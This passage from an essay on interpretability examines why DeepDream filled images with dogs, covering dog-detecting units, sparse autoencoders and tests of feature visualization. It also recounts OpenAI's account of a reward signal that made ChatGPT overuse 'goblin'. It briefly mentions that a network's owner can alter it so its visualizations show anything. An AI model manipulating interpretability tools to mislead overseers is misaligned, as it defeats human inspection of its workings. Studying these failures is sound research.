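
The measures also work better for butterflies than for dogs. They test each unit against one ImageNet category at a time, and each of the 120 dog breeds is a separate category. A perfect detector of dogs in general would score badly on any one breed, because nearly all of its responses would be to the other 119. One measure compares a unit's average activation for a category with its average for everything else. For a unit whose visualizations people called "dogs", the top category on this measure was "monitor", although the photograph that activated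 the unit most was of a flat-coated retriever.

In their experiment with human volunteers, people looked at images generated for each unit and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of the volunteers said yes for only 11 of the 256 units (4.3 percent) in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues had found 15 units for dogs alone in the same layer of a network with the same design. The tasks were different, since Zhou's workers saw regions of real photographs and could answer with a texture or colour, but the gap suggests that the number of dog units found depends a good deal on how people look for them.

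*Zoom In* appeared four months before Gale and colleagues' paper, so its defence of meaningful units answers sceptics in general. The defence rests on seven tests that Olah and colleagues ran on units that detect curves. They generated images to excite the units, examined the photographs that did so, and tried artificial curves. They also rotated photographs to see whether the response passed from one unit to the next. The other three tests used the network's weights. Olah and colleagues worked out how the network builds a curve detector, checked that later units use the detector to recognise shapes such as circles, and set weights by hand, which reproduced much of the detector's behaviour. All seven tests are unlikely to mislead in the same way, even if one does.

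The evidence for dog-head units is thinner, consisting mainly of visualizations, photographs and the circuit. It doesn't include the hit and false-alarm rates that Gale and colleagues ask for. The seven tests are good at showing that a curve or a head excites a unit, but less good at showing that nothing else does.

DeepDream can produce dogs without perfect dog detectors. Gale and colleagues accept that their butterfly unit responds to some feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere, and units that respond this loosely to fur or muzzles would be enough to fill a picture with dogs.

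Researchers can also find out what a unit does by removing it. An earlier study had found that removing units selective for one category did no more harm to overall accuracy than removing others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) re-examined that result. Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single category, however. Bau and colleagues removed four units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, from a layer of 512. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5 percent, yet accuracy over all categories fell by less than one point. The nearest equivalent for animals is in Olah's slides, where InceptionV1 misclassified animals that faced right after losing its unit for right-facing heads and necks. The slides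 don't include an error rate.

### Looking for features across units

Because of superposition, researchers have turned from studying single units to studying patterns across many units. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It approximates a layer's activations x as a sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is a pattern across the units and each f is that pattern's strength. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one input. Ideally, the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over its dog units would appear as a separate pattern.

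*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to the network's first five layers, which end just below mixed4a. It found curve detectors for angles that no single unit covered. It also split a unit that prefers boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. These are selected examples, and the layers are too low for most dog features. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) also covers only layers below mixed4a.

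In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied higher layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4b he found features for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both feed into a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds into features for fluffy white dog fur and dog legs in mixed4d. This resembles the circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by studying single units, so the left and right pathways are probably not an artefact of looking at units one by one.

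Bozoukov doesn't count the dog features, and a count might not mean much. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examines InceptionV1's curve detectors and finds that single units and sparse-autoencoder features both split one continuous range of angles into pieces. Dogs' heads also turn through a continuous range, so the number of "dog-head features" could depend on how finely a method divides it.

The position of the dog features in the network may be better evidence than their number. Bozoukov describes mixed4c, DeepDream's default layer, as a mixture of animal poses and general animal features, with features for particular breeds mostly in the later layers mixed4d and mixed4e. If that is right, DeepDream's usual pictures come from a layer that detects animal faces in general, which suggests that the dogs come mainly from shared features rather than from features that distinguish breeds. The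 evidence is only suggestive, because Bozoukov worked from examples and the breed labels also influence the lower layers during training.

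## What the pictures were taken to show, and how far to trust them

Google's engineers presented DeepDream as a way to check what a network had learned, and other people soon drew wider lessons from its pictures. How well the pictures support those lessons depends on how much of each picture comes from the network rather than the method.

### Drawing with a classifier

Mordvintsev and colleagues were surprised that networks trained only to tell images apart have "quite a bit of the information needed to generate images too". They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels to raise a network's score for "banana", and got recognisable bananas.

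This worked well only after the engineers added a requirement that the image have statistics like a photograph's. For example, neighbouring pixels should usually have similar colours. The pictures of bananas therefore reflect that requirement as well as what the network had learned.

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues puts this in a general form. The program looks for the image x that maximizes a(x) − R(x), where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit and R(x), the regularizer, is a penalty for looking unlike a photograph. One common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A striped row of four pixels with brightness 0, 100, 0, 100 has a total variation of 300, while a smooth row of 0, 33, 67, 100 has only 100. The program will draw the stripes only if they raise the activation by more than the extra penalty. The penalty suppresses static,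 but also real fine detail, such as fur.

Much of the history of feature visualization is a search for better penalties. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues used almost none when they introduced activation maximization in 2009. Without a penalty, the program usually produces the static that DeepDream's random shifts help to suppress. If it starts from a photograph, it may produce an adversarial example, such as a slightly altered photograph of a school bus that still looks like a bus but that the network labels "ostrich". By 2015 other researchers had tried total variation and blurring. DeepDream added random shifts and multiple picture sizes.

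DeepDream may have mattered more to science for the research it encouraged than for anything its pictures proved. Two of its three creators, Mordvintsev and Olah, later wrote *Feature Visualization* (2017) with Ludwig Schubert. Their main technical addition was to treat the picture as a sum of waves, from those that form broad areas of colour to those that form fine detail, and to rescale the waves so that the fine detail grows more slowly. Olah then led the circuits research that traced how InceptionV1 assembles a dog's head. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show a DeepDream picture and write that it "sparked a great deal of excitement" in the field.

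*Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum. At one end, the program can generate any image, and it produces noise. At the other, researchers search a collection of real photographs for the ones that activate the unit most. Near that end are learned priors, in which a second network, trained on real images, generates the picture. These give the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts reflect the network under study and which the second network would have produced anyway.

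Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, tested whether the realism came from the generator alone. The generator is a second network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and their program adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. They trained three classifiers, each on the usual 1,000 categories from the challenge set and another 1,000 made from altered photographs. They cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They used the same generator throughout, and it had learned only from ordinary photographs. If the generator alone had supplied the realism, the altered categories should have produced normal-looking objects, but they produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out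 detail.

This is good evidence that the pictures reflect the classifier, at least for changes this large. The test doesn't show whether the generator would preserve something as subtle as the difference between two breeds' ears. The researchers judged the results by eye, and had chosen their settings to give the best-looking pictures. They designed their generator around one classifier, a variant of AlexNet, and the pictures got worse when they applied it to GoogLeNet. A poor picture therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned poorly.

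A further experiment helps to explain the legless dogs. The method often drew dog categories as blobs of texture rather than animals with four legs. The researchers found that only 4 percent of the training photographs of Irish terriers showed the dog in a standard, whole-body view, while 31 percent of those of table lamps showed a standard view. They moved the standard views into a separate category and trained a new classifier, and the pictures for that category showed terriers standing on their feet. The earlier dogs had lacked legs largely because the photographs seldom showed a whole dog. The same may be true of the dogslugs, although DeepDream usually works halfway up the network and also leaves out bodies for other reasons.

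### Dumbbells with arms

Mordvintsev and colleagues also argued that pictures can show when a network has learned a concept wrongly. A fork needs a handle and two to four tines, but its size and colour don't matter. They suggested that generating pictures of forks from a network would show whether it had learned this. Their best-known example is the dumbbell. When they maximized one network's dumbbell score, the pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network might never have been given a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

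A commentary in The Conversation compared this to believing that cherries occur only on top of ice cream sundaes, and concluded that such networks can't tell what is essential to an object from what merely tends to accompany it. The pictures show only that an arm raises the dumbbell score, not that the network needs the arm to recognise a dumbbell. A program that maximizes the score will add anything that raises it, even slightly. Finding out whether the arm is necessary would require testing the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor, and the blog post doesn't report such a test. If every dumbbell in the training photographs had an arm attached, nothing in the data would show that a dumbbell can appear without one.

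The arms are still a real finding about the network that photographs alone might not have revealed. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a mower on a lawn. The grass may or may not contribute to that response, but if a program starts from noise and draws grass while trying to excite the unit, the grass probably does matter. This inference is safest with weak penalties, because a generator that has learned from photographs of mowers might add a lawn simply because lawns were common in those photographs.

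A network called ResNet50 provides a more recent parallel. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) visualizes the units that contribute most to the network's "pineapple" category and finds that they respond to groups of fruit. Many of the training photographs for that category show pineapples among other fruit. The paper calls this a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has learned a peculiarity of its training set.

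### What the dogs were taken to mean

In *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, Hertzmann treats the dogs as an example of how a decision that looks trivial when people build a dataset can have surprising results years later. The organisers added the breeds in 2012 to make a contest harder, and three years later DeepDream was putting dogs in pictures of clouds. The lesson is fair, but nobody has measured how much the choice mattered. The 2011 list already had 32 kinds of dog and plenty of other animals, so DeepDream might well have drawn furry creatures without the extra breeds.

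Hertzmann also speculates about whether AI art would have taken off in the same way if DeepDream had produced only mutant cars or buildings. He finds pictures from networks trained on cars and places interesting but less powerful than the dogs.

A broader lesson is that a machine recognizes only what people have trained it to recognize. Mordvintsev and colleagues came close to saying this when they wrote that a network trained on animals "naturally" tends to interpret shapes as animals. The commentary in The Conversation treats the creatures in the sky as a fault. It says the network over-interprets images, and compares this to people seeing things in Rorschach inkblots or faces in toast. Transmediale reports that the artist Hito Steyerl thought the program seemed to conjure up a "technological unconscious".

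The experiments with other datasets support part of this, since networks trained on buildings produced images of buildings. But DeepDream strengthens a middle layer's faint responses without using the layers that score the categories, so the dogs are not classification errors. In ordinary use, the higher layers would combine a faint response to a snout with responses to the rest of the picture, and the snout usually wouldn't change the label. A network may label a dish of meatballs correctly and still respond to fur and eyes enough for DeepDream to turn the meatballs into dogs.

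Viewers also have a bias, because people are quick to notice faces and eyes. They are likely to remember a picture with three snouts and a lot of swirling texture for the snouts. The comparison with seeing faces in toast applies to viewers at least as well as to the network. Without counts of what the pictures contain, it is hard to know how much of DeepDream's reputation for dogs comes from this bias.

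### Tests with people

If a visualization shows what a unit responds to, it should help a person predict the unit's behaviour. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), with 10 participants in one experiment and 23 in another. Each participant studied reference images for one channel, then looked at two new photographs and chose the one they expected to activate the channel strongly. The reference images were either pictures made by the 2017 method or real photographs that strongly activated the channel.

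Participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with the synthetic pictures and 92 percent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 percent. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. When they had only one reference image, the scores fell to 65 and 73 percent, respectively. Experts did no better than beginners, and choosing channels whose pictures looked especially clear didn't make a significant difference either.

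However, the design gives photographs an advantage. The two images in each question were also ImageNet photographs, so a participant could sometimes succeed by picking the one that looked more like the references, without working out what the channel detects. The questions were also easy, because one photograph was among those that activated the channel most and the other was among those that activated it least.

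Most of the difference disappeared in a harder task. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. To do this, they had to judge which part of the picture mattered, which feature visualization should be good at showing.

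| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 68% |
| Real photographs and other alternatives | 66–67% |

The researchers recruited 323 people online. Even with no references, participants scored above 50 percent, perhaps because they could guess that hiding the main object would matter most. The synthetic pictures added about eight points, and the photographs added nearly as much. Feature visualizations are therefore informative about a unit, but there is little sign that they are more informative than a good set of photographs. This is reassuring about the dog-head units, which Olah and colleagues had also checked against photographs.

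### Tests on the network

People can find a picture helpful even if the network processes it quite differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for such a difference in InceptionV1. They fed the network visualizations of its final category scores, such as a picture made to maximize "cat", and compared the activations in each layer with those from real photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 means the visualization resembles cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does.

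For roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the score was close to 0. In those layers, activations from a cat visualization resembled those from a cat photo no more than activations from a pizza photo did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

Some difference in the lowest layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat needn't have the same colours and textures as a photograph. The mismatch is more worrying in the middle layers, where the network is supposed to detect parts of objects. But the experiment tested only pictures made for the final categories. It didn't test pictures made for middle-layer units, such as the dog-head detectors, or pictures made by DeepDream, which usually starts from a real photograph.

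Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing a function's extremes is not enough to predict the rest of it. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and feature visualization finds an image that gives 0 and another that gives 10. For any other image, a guess of 5 can't be wrong by more than 5. No way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another function with the same extremes that behaves differently in between. This is true of neural networks in general, and even of functions that only ever increase. Geirhos and colleagues show separately that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualizations show whatever that person likes.

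The theorem rules out a guarantee, but visualizations can still work well most of the time. Borowski's participants did much better than chance, although their questions used only photographs with activations near the extremes, where the theorem limits success least. There is less evidence for moderate activations, which most photographs produce. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest ideas about a network, not to confirm them, and always checking them against other evidence. By that standard, a DeepDream picture full of dogs is a good reason to look for dog detectors but poor evidence of how many there are.

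### Newer methods

Researchers still use activation maximization. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features found by sparse autoencoders, with total variation and random transformations much like those of ten years ago. Real photographs can also be hard to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that a feature in an early layer may respond to a single small patch, so the whole photograph reveals little about it, and the paper shows the patches instead.

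Görgün and colleagues replaced the objective of maximizing an activation. Their method, VITAL, records how strongly each channel responds across a set of real photographs, then draws an image with a similar spread of responses. An eye detector that responded in forty places would make the picture score worse unless real photographs had the same effect, so this objective should discourage the repeated eyes of a dogslug.

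The results are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, correctly identified the category of 67 percent of the pictures VITAL drew from ResNet50, compared with 7 percent of those the 2017 method drew from it and 69 percent of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions were also closer to the correct category for VITAL's pictures. But VITAL starts with photographs from the category it is drawing, so some of the resemblance comes from those photographs. It would probably do well on Geirhos's comparison for the same reason, so a good score there would mean less.

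Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explicit formula to try to balance realism against activation. They draw each image x with a probability proportional to p(x) × exp(βs(x)), where p(x) is its probability among natural images and s(x) is the strength of a feature in it. With β at 0, this gives ordinary images. With β at 1, an image in which the feature has strength 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely, relative to one in which it has strength 0. Raising β favours the feature more and realism less. In practice, p(x) comes from an image generator trained on photographs, so it is again difficult to separate what the generator learned from what the network learned.

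### Goblins in ChatGPT

Current chatbots can also pick up a recurring motif from training, and in at least one case the developer has traced the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

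The main clue was that the goblins were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality ChatGPT offered at the time. It produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblins, which made them about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. A general fashion for goblins on the internet wouldn't explain that concentration.

OpenAI then examined the reward signals from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company checked, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. During training, mentions of the creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to answers with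 them.

Reward therefore seems to have started the habit, and frequency in the data then helped it spread. Some of the model's answers went back into later training data, where OpenAI found many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data. It doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward, which would be the most direct test, or explain why the scoring system favoured goblins. But it had records of what training had rewarded, so its explanation is better supported than any for DeepDream's dogs.

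Hertzmann's lesson applies well to ChatGPT's goblins, since a minor decision about one optional personality affected unrelated answers. But the goblins are only partly comparable to the dogs. ChatGPT produced goblins in ordinary conversations, so counting them measures a tendency of the model itself, whereas DeepDream's dogs appeared only after a program had strengthened them step by step, so a count of them also reflects that program.
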